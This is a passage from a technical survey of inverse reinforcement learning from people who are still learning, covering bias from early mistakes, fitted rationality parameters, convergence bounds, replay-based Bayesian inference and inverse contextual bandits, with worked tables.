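The observer can also try to keep the early choices out of the record, most cleanly by letting people practise first. If the person in the example makes 20 unrecorded choices, the next 20 give an estimate of 0.95 instead of 0.55. Practice works well when the person is learning a skill, such as steering a robot. It is less useful for the film viewer, who has to watch the films to learn their own tastes. Practice also removes the exploratory choices that, as Guo and colleagues argued, can show how much worse the rejected options are.

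If the record already exists, the observer can discard the beginning. This reduces the bias but leaves fewer choices to learn from. Suppose the observer has 40 choices:

| Choices discarded | Estimated weight | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| First 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| First 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the total error, which combines the bias and the spread. Discarding 10 choices barely changes the total error, and discarding 20 increases it. With a longer record, discarding choices adds less to the spread, but there is also less bias to remove.

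The observer would also find it hard to tell where to cut. They might wait until the share of A choices stops rising, but in a block of 20 choices this share varies by about 0.10 through chance alone. Between the 11th and 30th choices the person is, on average, only 0.03 short of their final probability of choosing A, so the observer couldn't see that they were still learning.

Down-weighting is less drastic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) presents IRLEED, a method for combining data from several people of different ability. IRLEED assumes each demonstrator has a fixed policy with its own β and acts on the true weights plus a personal error. When the method updates the shared weights, each demonstrator's influence is proportional to their β, so erratic demonstrators count for less. An observer could apply this to a learner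 by treating each session as a separate demonstrator.

One IRLEED experiment comes close to this situation. It used one demonstration each from a fully trained, a partly trained and a barely trained controller for a simulated hopping robot. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than a standard method did, but less than could be learned from the fully trained controller's demonstration alone, so in this case discarding the poor data would have been better than down-weighting it.

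IRLEED also cannot separate the shared weights from the personal errors using the likelihood alone, because the fit would be equally good if the shared weights were zero and the "errors" explained everything. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore add a penalty on large errors, which pulls the shared weights toward a compromise between the demonstrators. A compromise was a sensible guess in their grid-world simulations, where the personal errors were random with an average of zero. It is a worse guess for learners, whose errors often all point the same way. In the running example, every early belief is too low, so any average of them is also too low.

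### Letting β absorb the mistakes

The observer can change β instead of the data. Someone who makes many mistakes looks like someone with a low β, and an observer who assumes a low β treats each choice as weaker evidence of the person's preferences.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works on simulated people with biases that the Boltzmann formula does not describe. They fitted β to how these people behaved when pursuing a known reward function, then used that β to infer an unknown one. Fitting β gave better results than the default of 1 when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, but it did not help when they were too optimistic about their chances. The best-fitting β for optimists varied from one reward function to the next, and for strong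 optimism no reward function gave a good fit.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the inference from these demonstrations. It made little difference when people were asked which of two paths was better, because they nearly always chose correctly.

As with QVIRL, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse for the person than the best option by d, its probability under the true weights is at most exp(−βd). When d is 1, this probability is at most 0.37 if β is 1, but less than 0.01 if β is 5. An observer who assumes a high β will therefore reject the true weights after a few mistakes.

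Whether β can account for a learner's mistakes depends on how evenly the person learns about different features. Suppose the driver whose true weights are −1 per minute and +3 per unit of scenery starts with no opinion about either. If they learn about both at the same speed, then halfway through they act on −0.5 and +1.5, and a fully informed driver with half the β would make exactly the same choices. An observer who fixes the weight on a minute at −1 and fits β will get the scenery weight about right, with a lower β reflecting the early confusion. If the driver instead knows their weight on a minute from the start and learns only about scenery, then halfway through they act on −1 and +1.5. No value of β can scale the true weights to these, so the observer will underestimate how much the driver likes scenery.

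### Estimating expertise and preferences together

A calibration phase like the one in Ghosal and colleagues' study is not always possible, since it is hard to make someone want a reward function the observer has chosen. The alternative is to infer β from the same demonstrations as the weights. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) treats β as a measure of expertise and calculates a joint posterior over expertise and preferences. (The paper's β is a temperature, the inverse of the one used here, so experts have low values.) One version of the method compares a fixed list of candidates and holds the total size of the weights constant so that scale isn't confused with expertise. The other is a Markov chain on a grid, much like PolicyWalk, that changes the expertise level along with the weights at every step.

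They tested the method on simulated people steering a robot across a map with preferred roads and restricted zones. Five demonstrations were usually enough to tell whether someone had high, medium or low expertise, but good estimates of the preferences took about 15. When the observer instead assumed a wrong level of expertise, acting on the inferred preferences led to about 100 times as much regret. The comparison was harsh because the researchers always chose the wrong level from a different expertise group.

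The researchers also applied the method to recordings of six real people, with one trip each. For one person, the single trip wasn't enough to distinguish between two explanations, and the posterior had two peaks. One peak corresponded to a skilled driver who didn't care about using the preferred roads, and the other to a clumsy driver who didn't care about avoiding restricted areas.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues assume that expertise stays constant during the task and leave changing expertise to future work. If a person improves, a single β will be too high for the early choices and too low for the late ones. Overestimating β does the most damage early on, because that is when the person makes the mistakes.

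Giving each session its own β doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake. They construct cases where some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, yet the error of a standard likelihood method with a separate β for each demonstrator never falls below a fixed size. These are worst cases, and the observer sets each β from a known limit on that demonstrator's mistakes instead of fitting it.

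Their own method drops the likelihood. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit on how far from optimal the behaviour could be and rules out every reward function under which the behaviour would exceed that limit. If the demonstrator is still learning, the observer could set a loose limit for early sessions and a tight one for later sessions, so that early mistakes would rule out very little. But the observer has to know the limits, and one that is too tight can rule out the true reward. The method also gives only a set of possible rewards, without probabilities.

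### A guarantee for learners who converge

So far, the evidence that early errors wash out comes from one example with a convenient learning curve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result for learners whose policies converge to a Boltzmann policy. (They show that no such guarantee is possible for learners who are only known to have no regret.)

The analysis begins with repeated choices among a fixed set of options. At each step the person follows a Boltzmann policy with a constant β, using their current estimate of each option's reward. The analysis assumes that the largest error in these estimates at each step, summed over T steps, stays below some f(T) that grows no faster than T^α for some α between 0 and 1. The average of these errors is therefore below f(T)/T, which goes to zero as T grows. The person can learn by any method that meets this condition.

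The observer uses what the paper calls the averaging strategy. Before step t, it calculates the share p_t(a) of earlier choices that went to each option a. It then finds the rewards that would make a Boltzmann policy produce exactly these shares:

R_t(a) = (1/β) × [log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all options] + constant

The constant fixes the sum of the rewards, which the observer cannot infer from the person's choices. When every option has its own free reward parameter, this estimate is also the maximum-likelihood estimate for a stationary demonstrator, so the observer treats the person as if they had never been learning.

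Proposition 5 limits the error of this estimate. Let |A| be the number of options and κ_t the smallest probability of any option, either in the observed shares or in the person's final policy. Once the person has chosen every option at least once, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in any option's reward at step t is at most

(2 / βκ_t) × √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ_t) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

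The proposition sums this over all steps up to T. The first term is sampling error, which would remain even if the person had finished learning. The second is the learner's own error, averaged over the record so far. If f grows like √T, the total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error per step goes to zero.

The proof has three steps:

1. It compares the observed shares with the average of the person's actual choice probabilities. Each choice deviates from its probability at that moment by a random amount that averages zero. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far such deviations can add up, and it works even when the probabilities keep changing. The gap shrinks roughly like 1/√t.
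2. It compares those average probabilities with the final policy. If no reward estimate is off by more than δ, no Boltzmann probability is off by more than βδ/2. The average gap is therefore at most (β/2) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1).
3. It converts errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. The estimate uses logs, and the logs of two probabilities differ by at most the gap between them divided by the smaller one. This is where κ_t comes from.

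The result is more useful for its rates than for its numbers. In the running example, the total in f never exceeds 5, because each route's value is off by half the error in the believed difference. After 200 choices, the learner's term is about 0.09, while the actual bias it bounds is about 0.03. The sampling term at 95 percent confidence is about 2.3, although the values to be estimated are only 0.5 and −0.5. The bound falls below 0.5 only after about 6,000 choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their bounds can be tightened and whether the results hold for rewards that vary by chance.

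### Many states

Proposition 6 extends the result to situations where actions have later consequences. The observer counts choices separately in each state and estimates action values instead of rewards. Errors in each state are weighted by the square root of the share of time spent there, so rarely visited states count less. If the learner's total error in each state grows like the square root of the number of visits, the overall weighted error grows like the number of states times a factor that again grows only slightly faster than √T.

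The assumption is more demanding here because the person's estimates in each state have to improve with the number of visits to that state. But the value of turning left at a junction depends on where the left-hand road leads, so someone who passes the junction every day without ever exploring that road may keep misjudging the turn for years.

The observer also cannot resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, even after the early errors wash out, because the method fixes the sum of the action values in each state by convention.

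### Rarely chosen actions

The factor 1/κ_t makes both terms large if the person almost never chooses some option, because logs are very sensitive near zero. Mistaking a probability of 0.50 for 0.51 changes its log by 0.02, but mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 changes it by 0.69.

A few early mistakes can matter much more when the person strongly prefers one option. Suppose the weight in the running example is 4.6 instead of 1, so that the person eventually chooses B only once in 100 times. If they learn at the same speed, they still make about two extra B choices while learning. After 200 choices, they have chosen B about four times, where a settled person would have chosen it twice, and the observer estimates the weight at 3.8 instead of 4.6. With a weight of 1, two extra B choices among more than 50 lowered the estimate by only 0.05. So the argument that early errors wash out is weakest for the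 options that people like least.

The guarantee also starts only once the person has tried every option, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. With a film service that has thousands of titles, that may never happen. An observer who describes films by a few features can share evidence between titles, but the theorem does not cover that case. The researchers also conjecture that some method has an error without the factor of 1/κ_t when error is measured as the difference between the predicted and true choice probabilities. That would make sense, because a rarely chosen option has little effect on the predictions.

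### When the person learns too slowly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the estimate gets closer to the truth, but they do not study whether the observer's stated uncertainty is right. The reasoning below is based on their bound and the running example and is not a published result.

The width of the fixed-policy posterior shrinks like 1/√T, whether or not the person is learning. Its bias shrinks like the learner's average error, f(T)/T. If the average error falls faster than 1/√T, as in the running example, the bias becomes negligible relative to the width. If it falls more slowly, the posterior narrows faster than its centre moves toward the truth.

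For example, suppose the person's believed difference before choice t is 1 − 1/(t + 1)^(1/4). The belief still starts at zero and approaches the true value of 1, but it reaches only about 0.9 after 10,000 choices. This learner satisfies the paper's assumption, with an α of 3/4.

| Choices observed | Estimated weight | Standard deviation | Distance from truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
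| 100 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 11 |

The estimate keeps improving, as the theorem implies, but the observer becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. The late estimates are good enough for an assistant that needs only a rough idea of the weight, but an assistant that uses the posterior to decide when to ask a question would stop asking too soon.

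When the bias shrinks at a rate of exactly 1/√T, it shrinks only as fast as the standard deviation. For example, if the error in the believed difference is 1/√(t + 1), the estimate stays about 0.9 standard deviations too low, and a 95 percent interval contains the truth only about 86 percent of the time. If the person stops learning early, at a believed difference of 0.6, the assumption on f fails and the posterior concentrates around 0.6.

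An obvious check is to split the record in half and compare the estimates. For the slow learner with 10,000 choices, the first half gives 0.84 and the second half 0.89. That difference of 0.05 is close to the expected chance variation of 0.04, so the observer would probably see nothing wrong, even though the full-record estimate is six standard deviations from the truth.

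## Second view: put the learning process into the likelihood

An observer who knows how a person learns can build the learning curve into the likelihood. For the slow learner, the fixed-policy likelihood gave an estimated weight of 0.87 after 10,000 choices. With the learning curve included, the estimate is centred on the true value of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.025.

In the running example, where the person learns quickly, the difference matters mainly in short records. If each choice turns up as often as expected, the two likelihoods give these estimates and standard deviations:

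| Choices observed | Fixed-policy likelihood | Likelihood with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.89 ± 0.22 | 1.00 ± 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |

The likelihood with learning leaves more uncertainty about the weight after 20 choices because the early choices are weak evidence. Before the first choice, the person thinks the routes are equally good, so either choice has a probability of 0.5 whatever the weight is.

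These figures assume that the observer knows the learning curve exactly and has a record that goes back to the beginning.

### A product of changing policies

The probability of a whole record is always the probability of the first choice, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. As *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, makes explicit, all the factors come from one policy only if that policy is stationary and depends on nothing but the current state. For a learner, the factors depend on the past:

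P(actions | w) = Πₜ [ exp(β Q̂ₜ(sₜ, aₜ; w, hₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q̂ₜ(sₜ, b; w, hₜ)) ]

Here hₜ is the history of everything the person did and experienced before choice t, and Q̂ₜ is the estimate they had formed from it.

The fixed-policy likelihood uses the weights w to determine what each action is worth to a fully informed person, while the learning likelihood uses them to determine how rewarding each past experience was. Those experiences shape the person's estimates, which in turn shape their next choice. If a newcomer has never driven the scenic road, their weight on scenery has not yet affected their estimate of that road, so the observer infers nothing about that weight from their not taking it.

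### The algorithm of Giles and Chan

Giles and Chan describe a learner by two functions. One turns the learner's current parameters, such as a table of value estimates, into a policy. The other updates the parameters after each trajectory, which is one complete run through the task. Their algorithm takes a list of candidate weights and runs a separate simulated learner for each. Every simulated learner starts with the same parameters, and every candidate starts with its prior probability. For each recorded trajectory, in order, the observer then does the following for every candidate:

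1. Compute the policy that the simulated learner has at this point.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions under that policy.
3. Add the total to the candidate's log-posterior.
4. Fill in the rewards that the trajectory would have brought to someone with the candidate's weights.
5. Update the simulated learner with those rewards.

At the end, the observer rescales the posterior probabilities so that they add up to one.

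Step 4 is necessary because the record contains states and actions but no rewards. The same trip past a lake is a good experience for someone who likes scenery and a waste of time for someone who doesn't, so the simulated learners learn different things from it and diverge. The observer must also score a trajectory before updating on it, because otherwise it would judge the person's actions using information they learned only afterwards.

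### Three learners

The simulated demonstrators in the paper all keep a table of value estimates Q̂(s, a) that starts at zero, and all choose by a Boltzmann policy. After a trajectory they move the estimate for each action they took toward a target y:

Q̂(s, a) ← [N / (N + 1)] Q̂(s, a) + [1 / (N + 1)] y

If N counts earlier visits to that state and action, the estimate is the average of all the targets so far, and each new experience changes it less than the last. The learners differ in how they calculate the target.

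The direct-evaluation learner uses the discounted rewards that actually followed the action:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The Q-learning learner uses the immediate reward plus their current opinion of the next state:

y = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁)

V̂ is the average of the estimates in that state, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each action. (Textbook Q-learning uses the highest estimate instead of this average.) The TD(λ) learner blends the two:

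yₜ = rₜ + γ[λyₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ)V̂(sₜ₊₁)]

A λ of 0 gives the Q-learning target and a λ of 1 gives direct evaluation.

Suppose someone drives a dull road with a reward of −1 to a beach with a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. After the first trip, a direct-evaluation learner values the road at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A Q-learner who initially values the beach at 0 values the road at −1. On the second trip, the Q-learner's target for the road rises to 8 because they now value the beach at 10, and the average of the two targets is 3.5. A TD(λ) learner with a λ of 0.5 reaches 3.5 after one trip.

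So someone who learns by Q-learning might avoid the road the next day even if they loved the beach. An observer who assumed direct evaluation would take this as a sign that they disliked the beach.

### Apples and bananas

Giles and Chan illustrate the method with a choice between two actions, here called left and right. Left usually leads to an apple and right to a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are switched. The observer thinks the person is equally likely to prefer apples or bananas. The observer sees both the actions and the fruit. The person learns by direct evaluation.

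The first action is uninformative about the person's preference, because both simulated learners start with estimates of zero and go left with probability 0.5. The second action is informative because the person has now tasted a fruit. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1 and β is 1. If the person went left and got an apple, an apple lover now values left at 1 and goes left again with probability 0.73, while a banana lover values left at −1 and goes left again with probability 0.27.

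Giles and Chan's example stops after two rounds. Adding two more shows how the evidence depends on the order of events. The table gives the apple lover's estimates before each action. The banana lover's estimates are the same with the signs reversed.

| Round | Action and fruit | Apple lover's estimates (left, right) | Probability of action, apple lover | Probability of action, banana lover | Posterior for apples |
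|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, apple | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left, banana | 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Right, apple | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Right, apple | 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

By round 3, going left has given the person one apple and one banana, which average to zero for both candidates, so the choice is again uninformative. By round 4, the observer is fairly confident that the person prefers apples. An observer who assumed a fixed policy would have learned nothing from this record, because the two lefts and two rights would cancel exactly.

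A settled apple lover goes left because left usually produces apples, so their choices become less informative as ε rises. With β at 1, they go left with probability 0.88 when ε is 0, 0.73 when ε is 0.25 and 0.50 when ε is 0.5, where the action has no effect on the fruit and a fully informed person has no reason to favour either direction. The learner still reacts to the fruit they happened to get, which is a kind of superstition but reveals which fruit they like. Giles and Chan found that a learner can be more informative than a settled person in larger environments too.

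The advantage depends on the observer seeing the fruit. If the observer sees only the actions and ε is 0.5, an apple lover and a banana lover each repeat their first action with probability 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.5.

### Sampling the weights, β and the learning rate together

Giles and Chan use at most 25 candidates, so they can calculate every posterior probability exactly. Exact calculation is impractical with many weights. In most of their tests, they give the observer the learning rule and the true β. They leave larger sets of candidates and uncertainty about the learning rule to future work.

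The obvious extension is the Metropolis-Hastings procedure from stationary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with the learner's own parameters added to the walk. Let η be a constant learning rate between 0 and 1, the fraction of the error that the person corrects after each experience. The observer wants the joint posterior

P(w, β, η | record) ∝ P(w, β, η) × Πₜ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ; w, β, η, hₜ)

and can sample it as follows:

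1. Start from some w, β and η, and calculate the prior times the likelihood.
2. Propose new values by adding a small random step to each weight, to log β and to log(η/(1 − η)). The logs keep β positive and η between 0 and 1.
3. Reset the simulated learner to its starting estimates and replay the whole record. At each point, score the recorded action, fill in the reward under the proposed weights, and update the estimates at the proposed learning rate.
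4. Accept or reject the proposal by the usual rule, keep the current values as a sample and return to step 2.

The steps are symmetric on these scales, so the observer doesn't need to correct for asymmetric proposals as long as the prior for β and η is a density on the same scales. An observer who doesn't know the starting beliefs can add them to the walk in the same way.

The replay in step 3 has to cover the whole record because every estimate rests on all the earlier ones. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, write out this dependence for a simple learner whose estimates fade unless new rewards renew them. A reward received k steps before the latest update contributes

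β × η(1 − η)ᵏ × (value of the reward)

to the quantity that drives the next choice. Changing η therefore changes every term in the sum.

One shortcut is to keep only the most recent rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last five barely reduced accuracy in simulations, and that a longer memory added little when they fitted the model to data from mice choosing between two water spouts. This works when the influence of old rewards on the learner fades, so it would not work for Giles and Chan's learners, who average over everything they have experienced.

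When choices are one-off and the person's estimates start at zero, each estimate is the weights multiplied by a running average of the features the person has experienced. The observer can calculate those averages once for each learning rate and reuse them when a proposal changes only w or β.

When choices have later consequences, replaying a record often takes less computation than the planning that PolicyWalk requires, because these learners never plan and each step of a replay is just a small update. If the person instead learns a map and uses it to plan, the observer has to solve a planning problem at every step of every replay.

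Psychologists have fitted models of this kind to human and animal choices for years. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* describes the standard combination of a learning rule, which moves a value toward each reward, and a Boltzmann choice rule. In most of these experiments, the researcher gives the reward and knows its size, so the unknowns are the learning rate and how strongly the person responds to rewards. An observer inferring preferences must also work out what the person finds rewarding.

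Zhu and colleagues compared fitting methods on 1,000 simulated learners with 200 choices each. With two options, Monte Carlo sampling recovered both the choice probabilities and the parameters best. In the simplest case, it took about 1.4 seconds per learner, while a search from several starting points took 0.4 seconds and their fastest approximation took 0.01 seconds. They also proved that the fitting problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

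### Where the parameters trade off

A sampler that explores β, η and w together will find combinations that the choices cannot tell apart. The learning rate adds a second trade-off to the one between β and the scale of w. Early on, a person who learns slowly but cares a lot behaves almost exactly like one who learns quickly but cares less:

| Choice t | Probability of A with η = 0.1, βw = 1 | Probability of A with η = 0.05, βw = 2 |
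|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the product of η and βw matters for the first few choices, so the first ten hardly help to tell these two people apart. The observer has to wait until the curves level off, because the final level depends on βw alone.

If the weight is zero, the learning rate has no effect on behaviour, because however fast the person learns, they learn that there is nothing to prefer. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) reports the practical consequence for simulated participants whose choices depended only partly on learned rewards. When that dependence was weak, estimates of both the weight and the learning rate could be poor, even though the researchers fitted the right family of models and knew the noise level. Depending on the condition, 85 to 97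 percent of participants had several parameter settings that fitted exactly equally well. These ties arose partly because the choice rule ignored small differences in value, so a Boltzmann policy would produce fewer of them.

Noise can also distort the estimated learning rate. In simulations, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 well when choices were not too noisy. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate varied with the noise level and hardly at all with the true rate. Estimates of the noise level were much more reliable.

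How well the learning rate can be estimated depends heavily on the task. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the same response always had the same result, and the learning rate and the randomness of choice were so strongly linked that the researchers could not estimate both. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone and repeated the analysis with six other values to see whether the conclusions changed. By contrast, the simulations in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* recovered learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 well, except when choices were close to random. That experiment varied how noisy the outcomes were and how often they changed. Much of the difference is probably because people have to learn again when outcomes change, and each new adjustment gives the observer more evidence of how fast they learn.

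An observer who only wants the weights can treat β and η as nuisance parameters and keep the whole posterior, so that uncertainty about them correctly widens the posterior for w. Fixing a parameter instead is safe only if the result doesn't depend on the value chosen. Pooling data from several people also helps. *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, a tutorial for a software package, shows how to estimate learning rates for a whole group at once, so that data from the rest of the group improve the estimates for people with little data.

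### When the observer cannot see the rewards

Filling in the rewards works if the candidate weights and the record determine them, but often they do not. A viewer may enjoy a thriller more or less than one would predict from its features, and a doctor learns how a patient fared without the observer finding out. The person's beliefs then depend on events the observer never saw.

In principle, the observer can sum the likelihood over every possible history. If ε is 0.25 in the fruit example and the fruit is hidden, an apple lover repeats the first action with probability 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.62, which the observer uses as the likelihood of a repeat. But the number of possible histories doubles with each round and passes a million after 20. If rewards can take any value, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension for each unseen reward.

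*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) samples the unseen rewards instead. In its model, the person repeatedly chooses among options with known features. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features plus random noise. The person does not know the weights and holds a bell-shaped belief about them. For each choice, the person draws one set of weights from this belief and applies a Boltzmann policy to it. This procedure is a variant of Thompson sampling. They then receive the reward and update the belief by Bayes' rule.

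With a single feature of size x, a belief with mean m and variance v, and noise of variance σ², the update is

new variance v′ = 1 / (1/v + x²/σ²)

new mean m′ = v′ × (m/v + rx/σ²)

The reward r appears only in the mean, so the observer can work out exactly how certain the person is at every point, but not what their estimate is. For example, if m is 0 and v, x and σ² are all 1, the variance falls to 1/2 after one choice and the new mean is r/2, where the observer doesn't know r.

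The algorithm alternates between the hidden quantities and the estimate of the weights:

1. Guess the true weights and the person's starting belief.
2. Draw values for all the unseen rewards. Given the guess and the weights the person is currently supposed to have acted on, they follow a joint bell curve, so this step is exact.
3. Run the Bayesian updates with those rewards to get the person's belief before each choice.
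4. For each choice, draw two sets of weights from that belief and pick between them with a Metropolis-Hastings step, which favours the one that makes the observed choice more probable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Then adjust the guess from step 1 so that the sampled histories become more probable on average, and start again.

Later choices give the observer some idea of the unseen rewards. If a surgeon gives a liver to a patient with a certain feature and afterwards favours others with that feature, the sampler tends to fill in a good result for the first operation.

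The method samples the person's beliefs but gives only a single best estimate of the true weights. An observer who wants a posterior over the weights would have to sample them too. Step 4 is also approximate because it takes one step from two fresh draws instead of running the chain until it converges.

Hüyük and colleagues tested this on simulated doctors who allocated real donor livers to real patients. They simulated 500 decisions for each kind of doctor, with eight features such as age and kidney function. The table shows the total error in the eight estimated weights, averaged over five runs. Giving every feature equal weight would produce an error of 0.477.

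| Simulated doctor | Fixed-policy Bayesian estimate | Inverse contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule, draws from belief | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule, favours uncertain options | 0.258 | 0.148 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule, never explores | 0.266 | 0.141 |
| Switches to the true weights halfway | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Moves steadily toward the true weights | 0.266 | 0.225 |
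| Reaches the true weights, then forgets them | 0.251 | 0.246 |

The learning model has the smaller error in every row, even the first, where the fixed-policy model is correct. The fixed-policy model's larger error there must have another cause, such as the prior or a sampler that had not converged. Its results in that row also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.24. Some of the learning model's advantage in the other rows may have the same cause. For the last two doctors, whose beliefs did not follow Bayes' rule, the learning model brought little or no gain.

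The tests also show the problem with cutting the record into periods and fitting each separately. For the doctor in the second row, the average error in the estimated beliefs was 0.14 with the learning model and 0.21 with one fixed estimate for the whole record. The error rose to 0.37 with five separate periods and to 0.41 with ten, because each period contained too few decisions. A learning rule avoids this by linking the periods, so every choice helps estimate the beliefs before and after it.

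A second version of the method drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change gradually. Hüyük and colleagues applied it to 2,500 actual allocation decisions from the United States. Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) gained importance during the 2000s, lost some toward the end of the decade and regained it after 2015. The algorithm had no information about policy, but these changes fit the history of allocation policy. A scoring system based heavily on the two measures came into use in 2002, exceptions to it then became more common, and some were capped in 2015.

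Nobody knows the doctors' true beliefs, so this agreement makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it. Hüyük and colleagues warn against running the method first and looking for explanations afterwards. Because this version models beliefs as drifting with no set endpoint, it cannot estimate the weights the doctors were learning toward, only describe what they appeared to value at each point.

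### Reading beliefs from choice probabilities

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that an observer without further information should estimate the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards, because the learner's choices depend only on those beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues can estimate the true weights because they assume much more, including how the unseen rewards arise and how the person responds to them.

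Petriconi and colleagues study learners who choose option a with probability

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ) / σₐ)

Here μₐ is the learner's estimate of the option's average reward, σₐ is their uncertainty about it and v is a known S-shaped curve. The threshold κ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. As in the liver model, the observer can calculate σₐ from the record of choices if it knows the starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. It then inverts v to get (μₐ − κ)/σₐ and multiplies by σₐ to get μₐ − κ. Subtracting this value for one option from the value for another cancels κ and leaves the difference between the learner's estimates of their average rewards.

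If v is the cumulative normal curve and both uncertainties are 1, probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 imply a believed difference of about 1. Like the averaging strategy, this calculation is very sensitive to small errors in probabilities near zero. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only choices in which the learner picked a less popular option while that option and the learner's eventual favourite both still had a reasonable probability.

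The observer also has to know the probabilities, and a single choice reveals little about them. In one set of simulations, the learner kept the same policy for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices so that the observer could estimate the probabilities by counting. Few people would keep the same policy for that long, so for a human demonstrator the observer would again need a model that links one choice to the next.

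### Demonstrations that build on earlier ones

A person's choices can depend on earlier ones even when the person isn't learning. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) studies people who push a robot arm to correct its movement. Each correction starts from the result of the previous one, so Hoegerman and Losey score the whole sequence together. A sequence is more probable if its movements earn a high reward and each stays close to the one before.

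This creates a problem for Metropolis-Hastings. To turn scores into probabilities, the observer must divide by the sum of the scores of every sequence of corrections the person could have made. This sum depends on the weights, so unlike the denominator of Bayes' rule, it does not cancel when the observer compares two candidate sets of weights. If the person chooses from a short list of actions, the observer can calculate a separate denominator for each choice, but this does not work for an arm, because it can move in infinitely many ways.

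Hoegerman and Losey use a method called double Metropolis-Hastings. For every proposed set of weights w′, an inner chain generates a made-up sequence D′ of the kind that someone with those weights would produce. If D is the real sequence, the observer accepts w′ with probability

min{ 1, [P(w′) P(D | w′) P(D′ | w)] / [P(w) P(D | w) P(D′ | w′)] }

Each unknown total now appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. In a simple test, the method took 20 percent longer than cruder approximations. Its accuracy is limited by the inner chain, which has to run long enough to produce realistic sequences.

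In a study with ten people and three tasks, treating the corrections as connected gave more accurate weights than treating them as independent, and double Metropolis-Hastings was more accurate than the alternatives. Participants often seemed to be fixing mistakes in their previous correction. The researchers had shown them the ideal movement beforehand, so they were not learning what they wanted.

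## Third view: read the weights from the direction in which the policy improves

The second view replays the person's experience, so the observer has to know both that experience and the person's learning rule. In the third view, the observer needs only snapshots of the policy at different times. If the person is getting better at pursuing what they want, the change from one snapshot to the next points toward higher reward, and the observer can look for weights that explain the change.

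*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a story about a board game. Alice learns the game by playing against her grandfather, while Bob, who speaks a different language, watches. Her grandfather is not an expert, so she can beat him after only a few games. Bob could copy her final strategy and play about as well as she does, but if he can work out what counts as winning, he may be able to beat them both.

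Bob learns little about the reward weights w from knowing only that a policy has improved. This gives him one inequality, which says that the new policy's expected total reward under w is higher than the old one's. The inequality rules out half of the possible directions for w. The methods below infer more from each change by assuming something about how the learner makes it.

### Two policies and one update

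Jacq and colleagues assume that the demonstrator wants reward but also likes to keep their options open. At each step the demonstrator gets the ordinary reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the policy, which is a measure of how random it is. (The paper writes α for 1/β.) The demonstrator works out the value Q₁(s, a) of each action, supposing that they will follow their old policy π₁ afterward, and then switches to

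π₂(a | s) = exp(β Q₁(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q₁(s, b))

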